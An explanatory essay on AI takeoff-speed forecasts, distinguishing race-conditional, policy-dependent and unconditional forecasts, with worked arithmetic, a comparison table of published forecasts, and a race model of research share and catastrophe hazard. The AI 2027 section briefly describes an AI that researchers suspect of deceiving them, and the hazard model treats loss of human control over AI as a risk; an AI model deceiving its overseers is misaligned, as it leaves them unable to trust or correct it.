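# Conditional and unconditional forecasts of AI takeoff speed, and their use in strategy

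## What makes a takeoff forecast conditional or unconditional?

Takeoff is the passage from AI that automates much of AI research to AI that far exceeds human experts. Forecasters have tried to estimate how long this will take, mostly using economic models and trends in AI capabilities. Their estimates depend partly on technical matters, such as how much more computing power a stronger system needs, and partly on what companies and governments decide, because developers who hold back will get there later than developers who race. A forecaster can assume particular decisions, make a separate forecast for each possible set of decisions, or average over them, and the same figure means something different in each case.

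On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published a conditional forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly a system that could replace a company's entire human research staff, would "likely arrive at some point in 2027", "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

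Deleting the parenthesis would leave a dated prediction, but one that makes a different claim. As written, the sentence commits the six authors to a view about technology: if nobody holds development back, the system will probably exist before the end of 2027. Without the condition, they would also need a view about politics, either that nobody will hold development back or that it would make little difference if somebody did. They clearly want development held back, since their next paragraph urges an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Readers of the shortened sentence would also have to guess the circumstances in which the date applies.

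### Timelines, milestones and speed

A timeline is the date at which AI reaches some milestone. Takeoff speed is how fast AI progresses after that, and forecasters measure it by the takeoff period, the calendar time between two milestones. An early date does not imply a fast takeoff. Companies might automate AI research in 2027 and take ten years to reach the next milestone, or automate it in 2040 and reach the next one within months.

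The forecast length of an AI takeoff depends on which start and end points the forecaster chooses. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to AI that could readily automate all of them. Across many runs of his model with varied inputs, the median was 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of runs fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had instead defined takeoff speed as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson's best guess for that period was less than a year.

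The AI Futures Project starts its clock inside the AI companies. Its milestones are these:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** AI for which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, as the AI Futures Project defined it in an August 2026 update.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
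- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Much of the dispute about takeoff speed concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that evidence of faster AI research helps predict when SAR will arrive but does not show how soon TED-AI will follow. He notes that people with long timelines usually expect the second step to depend on things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. If they are right, a slow takeoff could follow an early SAR.

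Developers can broadly either race or pace. Racing means advancing capabilities as fast as possible because rivals may arrive first. Pacing means deliberately advancing more slowly than is technically possible, and it includes pausing outright. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the contrast with a story that has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", which branch from roughly the same premises.

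Planners care about takeoff speed because it determines how much time they will have to notice problems, do safety research and write regulation once AI is doing much of AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report, recommends that governments decide in advance what should trigger a reassessment of their plans. One example is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Such a trigger is useful only if some time remains after it. An agency with three years left could investigate, consult and legislate, but with six months left it could probably only carry out measures it had already prepared. The report also warns that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

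In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz rejects any plan that would take too long if superintelligence arrived in 2027. He also rejects any plan that assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

### Three kinds of forecast

The November forecast for SAR is race-conditional, meaning it applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. It does not predict that developers will race. If governments imposed a long pause in January 2027 and no SAR existed at the end of the year, that would not show whether the forecasters were right about the technology, because the forecast's condition would not have been met.

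Forecasters attach technical conditions as well. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, bases its dates on the assumptions that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training does not increase. A planner can do little about many technical conditions except watch whether they come true, but people decide whether developers race, and some of those people read the forecast.

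A policy-dependent forecast gives a separate answer for each policy that developers or governments might adopt. The two endings of *AI 2027* come close to one in narrative form, though without a probability for each branch. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved closer to a numerical version when it began to simulate the leading developer's training run explicitly, which lets it estimate the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's July 2026 proposal would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, requiring more transparency from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries. The year 2040 is a target, not a prediction, but proposing it shows that the group thinks policy can change when superintelligence arrives.

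An unconditional forecast averages the forecasts for all possible policies, weighting each by how likely the policy is. Making one requires estimating both how fast AI would advance under each policy and how likely governments and companies are to choose it. Expertise in machine learning helps with the first estimate but only a little with the second.

Quoting or using a race-conditional forecast as if it were unconditional is an error that can be called the dropped condition. It is easy to make because the condition usually sits in a subordinate clause, which summaries tend to leave out. The November post's title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", has no "if" in it. Two days later the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a headline that translates roughly as "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune: superhuman AI researcher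 may come next year". Only the body of the article includes the condition that frontier research does not markedly and deliberately slow down.

Tadepalli's essay of 22 November gives the group's 35–65% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027, then summarizes the forecast as "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." The summary omits both the condition and the probability. This barely affects his own argument, because he disputes the technical pace and would presumably dispute it even assuming a race. The omission would matter a good deal to an official who copied the sentence into a briefing about whether to regulate. Mowshowitz quoted the forecast with its condition and added that if companies or governments pace or pause development, "these timelines become longer".

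### Two meanings of "unconditional"

People can drop a forecast's condition when they quote it. Forecasters can also leave the condition out of the original forecast, and then readers can't recover it by checking the source.

In an appendix to its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not been clear whether it was forecasting when milestones would actually appear or when they would appear if development went as fast as was technically feasible. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasters had adjusted for slowdowns with non-technical causes. In practice they had not thought much about the question, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. The group's forecasts are now conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, which it considers more informative than trying to guess the likelihood of various levels of slowdown.

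People use "unconditional" in two senses. It can mean an average over possible policies, in which the forecaster has allowed for the chance of a slowdown, or it can mean only that no condition is stated next to the number. A forecast of the second kind may be race-conditional, if its makers took a race for granted, or it may mix estimates that several people made under different assumptions. The word is best kept for the average. When a number has no stated condition, readers can't tell what it assumes without asking the forecaster.

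In the November post, the sentence on SAR includes the clause about slowdown, but the next sentence, which gives a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, does not. Readers who know the rule in the August appendix will assume the clause applies there too, but someone who sees the TED-AI figure alone could reasonably take it for an all-things-considered forecast.

### Averaging over policies

An average over policies follows from the law of total probability. Write "fast" for a takeoff shorter than some stated period. Then

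P(fast) = Σ P(fast given policy) × P(policy)

where the sum runs over every policy that developers and governments might adopt. The list of policies has to cover all the possibilities without overlap, so that their probabilities add up to 100%.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that takeoff has a 70% chance of being fast if racing continues and a 20% chance under a slowdown, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30%, which leaves 70% for continued racing. Then

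P(fast) = (0.70 × 0.70) + (0.20 × 0.30) = 0.49 + 0.06 = 0.55

The unconditional forecast is 55%. The race-conditional forecast is 70%, and the policy-dependent forecast consists of two uncombined figures, 70% and 20%.

Readers who aren't told whether a forecast is conditional can misjudge the chance of a fast takeoff in either direction, even if their arithmetic is correct. A reader who mistakes the race-conditional 70% for the unconditional forecast of 55% overstates the chance by 15 points. A reader who assumes that the 55% is conditional on racing, and adjusts it for a possible slowdown, gets (0.55 × 0.70) + (0.20 × 0.30), or 44.5%, which is too low because it counts the slowdown twice.

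Even when correctly labelled, 55% is the wrong figure to plan with once the policy is known, because the chance is 70% if developers race and 20% if they slow down. The problem is more striking with durations. Suppose, again with invented figures, that takeoff would last one year under racing and ten years under a slowdown. With a 30% chance of a slowdown, the expected length is 3.7 years. A planner who prepared for a takeoff of that length would be far too slow if developers raced and would hurry needlessly if they slowed down.

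Averaging also discards the information that a decision-maker most needs. Here are three imaginary forecasters who all announce the same unconditional figure:

| Forecaster | Chance of fast takeoff if racing continues | Chance of fast takeoff under a slowdown | Chance of a slowdown | Unconditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 30% | 55% |
| B | 60% | 10% | 10% | 55% |
| C | 55% | 55% | any | 55% |

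A and B think a slowdown would make an enormous difference to the speed of takeoff, though B doubts that it will happen. C thinks it would make none. A minister deciding whether to press for a slowdown should want to know which of them gave her the forecast, and she can't tell from the 55% alone. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that a decision-maker who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular course of action would change that chance. They recommend that forecasters build their work around conditional questions, such as how a projected timeline changes under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios.

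An unconditional forecast is useful to people whose choices cannot noticeably affect whether the leading developers race, such as a saver choosing a pension or a small firm choosing a ten-year lease. For them, a well-made average is the right summary of their uncertainty, though they still need to revise it as the chance of a slowdown changes. That chance was unsettled in late 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* (thezvi, December 2026) that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published a second essay calling on the industry to pace the frontier, and that OpenAI had proposed a measurement that could help with pacing.

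The unconditional forecast has a further defect for someone with influence over policy, because it includes a guess about what she will do and changes when she acts. With forecaster A's figures, each ten-point rise in the chance of a slowdown lowers the chance of a fast takeoff by five points, provided that the 20% describes what a slowdown would cause, not just what tends to accompany one. If the minister's efforts raise the chance of a slowdown from 30% to 60%, the unconditional forecast falls from 55% to 40%. If she gives up on a slowdown and its chance drops to 10% as a result, the forecast rises to 65%.

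## What do published takeoff forecasts assume about racing and policy?

Forecasters seldom say whether a number is conditional on a race. Readers usually have to infer it from the wording of a sentence, an appendix or a model's equations. Many of the best-known forecasts are about timelines rather than takeoff. They are included here because planners use both in the same arguments, and because the wording of a timeline question often shows whether the answer allows for regulation.

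### Spending in Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report measured takeoff from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks. It gave about a 10% chance that takeoff would last less than three months, 25% for less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten years.

His model ties AI capability to effective compute, the computing power used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Effective compute grows when developers spend more on training, when chips get cheaper and when algorithms improve. As AI automates more tasks, it takes over some of the research on chips and algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster.

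Davidson's model makes its assumptions about behaviour through spending. He supposed that once AI could do enough valuable work, companies and governments would "wake up" to it and raise their spending much faster than before, until they reached limits on money and chips. The model has no step in which governments respond to the same evidence by restricting training. Its equations therefore make the forecast conditional on people investing more in response to valuable AI, and on nobody stopping them.

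An example with invented figures shows how much spending growth matters. Suppose that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, that algorithms become 30% more efficient each year, and that AI does not yet help with the research. If spending triples every year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 5.1, each year, and going from 20% to full automation takes about 5.7 years. If spending stays flat, effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.7 each year, and the same change takes more than 17 years.

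Davidson's guess about spending has so far held up better than his guess about algorithmic progress. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, who made a similar forecast in 2020, were close on willingness to spend and roughly foresaw the boom in data centres. But they put algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was running at 200%. At 200%, the gap in the example above closes in 3.7 years if spending triples annually and in 6.8 if it stays flat. Faster algorithmic progress shortens takeoff and makes the spending assumption matter less, though a government that restricted training would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

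### *AI 2027* and its two endings

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has a single storyline until autumn 2027, when a committee overseeing the leading company votes on whether to keep using an AI that researchers suspect of deceiving them. In the race ending, the company keeps using it. In the slowdown ending, the company returns to an older system and builds more transparent successors, but still reaches superintelligence months later. The takeoff supplement forecasts about a year between a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence in spring 2028.

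The scenario's two endings share everything that happens before the vote, and until then the companies race. Readers can therefore compare two choices made late in 2027, but the scenario doesn't show what would have happened if governments had acted in 2025 or 2026, or if a slowdown had lasted for years.

The dates in AI 2027 were also earlier than its forecasters' medians. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander explained that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, but the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year. Others on the team had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. In a later discussion, *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025*, a co-author confirmed that the scenario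 was faster than the team's medians but close to most of their modes.

Another participant in that thread objected to how they had found the mode. As he understood it, they repeatedly asked what was most likely to happen next, and this gives dates that are too early. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of taking a month and a 10% chance of taking a year. Choosing the likelier outcome at each step gives a total of ten months. But the chance that every step takes a month is only 35%, while the chance that exactly one takes a year is 39%, so the most likely total is 21 months.

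The same habit tends to leave regulation out of a story. If governments have a 3% chance of imposing a slowdown in any given month, a writer who always chooses the likeliest next event will never include one, even though the chance of at least one slowdown over two years is 52%. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly avoided this problem by writing the second ending, but only for the one point where the story branches.

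### The AI Futures Model and its updates

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the scenario's forecasting method with the AI Futures Model, which simulates how far AI speeds up its own development. Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow AC within a year and a 60% chance that it would within three years. He had raised both figures above the model's output, mainly because the model leaves out the help AI might give with designing and making chips.

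The 2026 updates mostly changed the dates. By April, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had found that the length of coding tasks AI can complete was rising faster than the forecasters expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI became about a year and a half earlier. The update attaches no condition about slowdowns to any of these dates.

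In August the condition appeared in the summary, directly before the new numbers: "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for AC:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
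| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The right-hand column shows how much uncertainty remains even if companies develop AI as fast as they can. Under that assumption, Lifland gave a 10% chance that they would still lack an Automated Coder in late 2070. Regulation can't explain that 10%, because the assumption rules out regulatory delays.

The group calls these its "all-things-considered" forecasts, but the adjustments that Lifland and Brendan Halstead describe in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* are all technical and don't cover politics. Lifland allowed for unknown errors in the model and for shortages of training data. Halstead capped the length of takeoff from AC to TED-AI in many of his simulations, to allow for AI speeding up chip production. In a quarter of them he also set a minimum of six months, in case some steps can't be hurried.

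The racing assumption also enters through the data. The August update includes a simple formula for when AC will arrive, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months until uplift reaches 20. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The formula has no policy term, but the five-month doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff during months of intense competition, so extending it assumes that the competition continues.

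Stating the condition made the forecasts from August onwards clearer but harder to compare with earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from mid-2028 in April to November 2027 in August. Some of that shift could come from dropping an allowance for slowdowns, if he had been making one, and the published figures aren't enough to separate this from the effect of new evidence.

By November the wording had changed again, to "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is a looser condition, because a company that paused for two weeks would no longer be going as fast as technically feasible but might not count as having slowed down substantially. The forecasts changed much more than the wording. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, put SAR at 50% before 2029, but by November the whole group thought it likely during 2027.

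### The evidence that moved the November forecast

Lifland and colleagues said that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced the change more than any other single piece of evidence. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on his blog, thezvi. METR thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI.

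The doubling comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks over the next twelve months in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data, although it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work. Those are all technical limits, so the finding does not cover whether a government or a company might choose to stop.

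To use the report, the AI Futures Project combined METR's two figures into one estimate of the speed-up due to AI alone, 1.7 times. That matches 2 raised to the power 0.8, or 1.74. The same arithmetic on METR's plausible range gives 1.2 to 2.4. The forecasters then kept only the model runs that reached 1.7 by November 2026, and the median date for SAR in these runs was February 2027. But even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of such a speed-up by then had been below 4%, so the February 2027 median comes from very unlikely runs. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and it is probably better to rely on those.

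According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in 2023–25 may have been unusually slow. METR also said the estimate could be too low if further automation speeds up progress again. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the minor news site Bot Mutiny, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. If those figures are right, some of the acceleration may be specific to Anthropic.

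Outsiders can't check much of this, partly because competition between developers limits what gets published. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the material is commercially sensitive and that publishing it might show rivals how to go faster.

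The writer and technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible and prefers the figures OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside their own companies. He finds that AI completes research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward himself to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and the original *AI 2027* curve is more than 100 times too long.

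If growth is exponential, a gap of that size matters less than it seems to. Naam himself points out that a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings, which take 28 months at the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo assumed in April. Naam's stronger claim is that the length of task AI could complete at OpenAI rose far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. If so, AI would reach the later milestones much later than a two-year delay suggests.

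Naam and METR studied different companies and measured different things, so both could be right about what they saw. Naam, like METR, thinks that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark. They differ over what caused the acceleration at Anthropic. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is only one of the inputs a company can buy.

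His objection would hold even if every company raced as fast as it could, so it applies to the forecasters' view of the technology and not to their condition about racing.

### Forecasts that resolve on events

On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, users predict when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". In late July 2026 the community forecast was October 2032. For a less demanding system, which the site calls "weakly general AI", it was August 2028. Metaculus scores these forecasts against what actually happens, so forecasters who want a good score have to allow for the chance that a treaty delays development.

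The Metaculus date is by design an average over possible policies. Nobody can see how much weight the roughly 1,900 forecasters give to regulation, and some may not have thought about it. The question also requires a public announcement, so if a government took over the leading project and kept the result secret, the question would stay open after the system existed.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a median 80% chance that most of the institute's panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, defined as AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.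 These dates allow for slowdowns that delay AGI within this century, but not for any that delay it until 2100 or later.

Most of the gap between these dates and the AI Futures Project's much earlier ones must come from disagreement about technology, not from the chance of regulation. Multiplying the panel's two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of general AI by 2050. A panellist who shared the November view of the technology would think general AI at least 90% likely by 2050 if racing continues. To arrive at 40% overall, she would have to give racing no more than a 44% chance and believe that any slowdown would last beyond 2050, and few people expect that. However, the panel answered in April and May, months before METR's report came out.

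Metaculus and the institute's panel forecast dates for single milestones rather than the length of a takeoff. The four years between Metaculus's two median dates are a poor guide to the time between the milestones, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median gap, and different groups of forecasters answered the two questions.

### The condition in the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The respondents gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist by 2047. AI Impacts told them to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a ban on using such machines would not change the answer. It also told them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

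Respondents could read that assumption in different ways. A nuclear war would clearly break it, and a rule that merely slowed development by 20% probably would not. A worldwide ban on large training runs is less clear, because one researcher might see it as a major disruption of science and another as ordinary regulation. The 2047 figure is therefore a conditional forecast, but its condition is not exactly racing, and different respondents may have ruled out different policies. The researchers' answers were also very sensitive to wording unrelated to policy, since the median moved to 2116 when the survey asked about automating all human occupations.

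### Should forecasters leave regulation out?

In 2022, Ajeya Cotra updated her personal timelines, moving her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. A commenter objected that a forecast leaving out regulation may omit the largest factor. The objection became stronger in September 2026, when the head of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed. Since people this influential disagree about a slowdown, a forecaster can't safely treat the chance of one as close to zero.

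The AI Futures Project leaves slowdowns out because it considers a forecast of the fastest feasible pace more informative. This is a good reason to publish a forecast that assumes racing, and it doesn't imply that regulation is unimportant. The November authors, who call for a pause, evidently think regulation could matter a great deal. But someone who wants to know when SAR will actually exist has to add the probabilities of slowdowns, and can do so only if the forecast is still presented as conditional on racing.

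| Forecast | Quantity | Headline number | Condition, and where it appears | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Period from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 50% chance of less than three years | Spending rises sharply after a "wake-up"; in the model's equations | Race-conditional in effect |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Period from superhuman coder to superintelligence | About one year | Superhuman coder in March 2027 and no growth in training compute; in the supplement on takeoff | Race-conditional until the vote, then two branches |
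| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Period from AC to superintelligence | Lifland: 30% within one year, 60% within three | No clear condition on policy | Unclear |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Date of AC | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 | None | Unclear |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Date of AC | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 | "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible"; in the summary, with an explanation in the appendix | Race-conditional |
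| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Date of SAR; chance of TED-AI before 2028 | SAR in 2027; 35–65% for TED-AI | "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown"; in a parenthesis after the SAR forecast only | Race-conditional |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Date of the first publicly announced general AI | October 2032 | None; the question resolves on events | Average over policies |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Year in which most panellists agree that general AI exists | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | Arrival before 2100; in the statement of the result | Average over policies, leaving out futures without general AI by 2100 |
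| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Date of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance by 2047 | "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption"; in the question | Partly conditional |

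## How does racing set the speed of takeoff?

Dropping the condition from a race-conditional forecast would do little harm if developers advanced at about the same speed without racing. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to measure how much difference racing makes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In Gan's comparison, three companies that race take 18 months to get from AC to TED-AI, and the same companies take 69 months under a common rule that limits every developer's speed at once. Gan assumes the 18-month figure and works backwards to the strength of competition that would produce it, so only the 69-month figure is a result.

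### What developers choose and what they can't

Developers control several things that affect the speed of takeoff. The most direct is the research share, the fraction of a developer's computing power that it spends on improving capabilities. The rest runs models for customers or goes to safety research. A developer can change the split without buying more chips. Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use.

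Developers also choose how much computing power to buy, and in Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy, people influence takeoff mostly through this choice. They choose how much of their research to let AI do, and what to keep secret. A company could, for example, keep its newest model out of its own laboratories and work with an older one. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, lists all three choices among the things a regulator could act on.

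Developers don't choose how hard the remaining research problems are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the ratio of model size to training data. Each gain can be made only once, so later improvements take more effort. Once AI does all the research, progress will speed up only if the supply of AI research effort grows fast enough to make up for this. Economists measure this balance with r, the returns to research effort, and progress slows if r is below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an acceleration, though it relies on limited data and simplified assumptions.

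Chips may also limit the speed of takeoff. If experiments on frontier models need ever more computing power, a company with a million AI researchers could still lack the chips to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace computing power and gets opposite answers from two versions of its model. In the baseline, the two are strong substitutes, so automated researchers could keep speeding up progress. In the version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, so extra labour achieves little without extra chips. How easily labour can replace chips probably also affects how much racing matters, because a developer loses more by moving chips out of research when they are scarcer.

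### From research share to months

Gan measures capability by an index, F, which runs from 0 at AC to 1 at TED-AI. Each company, or lab, has its own computing power, K, which doubles every six months, and divides it in constant proportions. At full speed half goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Capability then advances at

rate of progress = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

where x is the research share. The term φ(F) is the productivity of research when the lab's own best model has capability F. Gan sets it to rise tenfold between the two milestones, because better models do better research. The exponent ε governs how much extra computing power helps. Gan sets it at ½, so quadrupling the computing power spent on research only doubles the pace.

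A takeoff like this starts slowly and ends fast. Over 18 months, an eightfold increase in computing power speeds up research by a factor of 2.8, and better models speed it up by a further factor of ten, so research ends up 28 times as fast as it began. A lab at full speed takes about 15 months to get halfway along the index and about three to cover the rest.

Adding up this progress over time gives T, the length of the takeoff in months at any constant research share:

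e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Here x₀ is the research share at full speed (50%), T₀ is the length of a full-speed takeoff (18 months), and γ = ln 2/12 is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, (xK)^ε, which doubles every year. The function φ drops out because it is the same at every research share and T₀ already reflects it.

Research capacity grows 2.83-fold over 18 months, so the bracket on the right of the formula is 1.83. Halving the share, x, for example, multiplies the bracket by √2, to 2.59. Adding 1 gives 3.59, and capacity takes 22.1 months to grow that much.

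| Research share | Takeoff period, AC to TED-AI | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months | Gan's starting assumption |
| 25% | 22.1 months | Stated by Gan |
| 10% | about 28 months | Arithmetic from the formula |
| 5% | about 33 months | Arithmetic from the formula |

Halving the share of computing power used for research adds only four months to takeoff, and cutting it by nine tenths adds only 15. This is partly because the pace of research scales with the square root of computing power, so at any given moment a lab with half as much for research still works at 71% of the pace. If computing power stayed flat and a full-speed takeoff still took 18 months, halving the share would stretch it to 25.5 months.

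Growing computing power brings that down to 22.1 months. A lab that halves its share always has the research computing power that a full-speed lab had six months earlier. It can therefore never fall more than six months behind, and because it makes some progress in its first six months, it ends up 4.1 months late. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the same fact to show how a lab that begins a year late can keep up, repeating the full-speed lab's research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half.

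By rough arithmetic from Gan's equations, the takeoff would last about 30 months if a lab kept half its computing power on research but never let a model better than AC help with it, so that φ stayed at its starting value. To get the same delay by cutting the research share alone, the lab would have to reduce it from 50% to less than 8%.

### Why labs choose a high research share

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), an earlier race model, has several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Taking more precautions therefore makes a team's victory safer but less likely.

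Suppose that two teams each consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and that the range of possible capabilities is one and a half times as wide as the range of safety levels. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the model's formulas in the 2013 report version give each team a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. With five teams, the chance is 70%. With two teams that know both capabilities, it is 52%, because a leader who knows that a rival is close cuts safety to stay ahead.

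Teams in that race take risks with safety, but the model doesn't specify how long takeoff lasts. Gan instead holds safety effort constant and lets labs choose their research share, so competition changes how many months takeoff takes.

The danger in Gan's model is a catastrophic failure or a loss of human control over AI. It has two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up with every month that passes. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up with every gain in capability. Safety research produces a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

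hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × rate of progress] × e^(−S)

At each level of capability, h gives the state hazard and k gives the step hazard. A year of safety research at the usual 5% share cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly hazard over the takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets this probability at 75% for a full-speed takeoff, which makes H about 1.39, and places three quarters of the hazard in the last three months.

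Slowing down lets a lab reach each level knowing more about safety, but it also exposes the lab to the risks of each level for longer. With Gan's numbers, the added knowledge lowers risk more than the longer exposure raises it. At the 50% research share, one more month of delay would lower H by 0.083, or 8.3% a month in Gan's terms. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add risk, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

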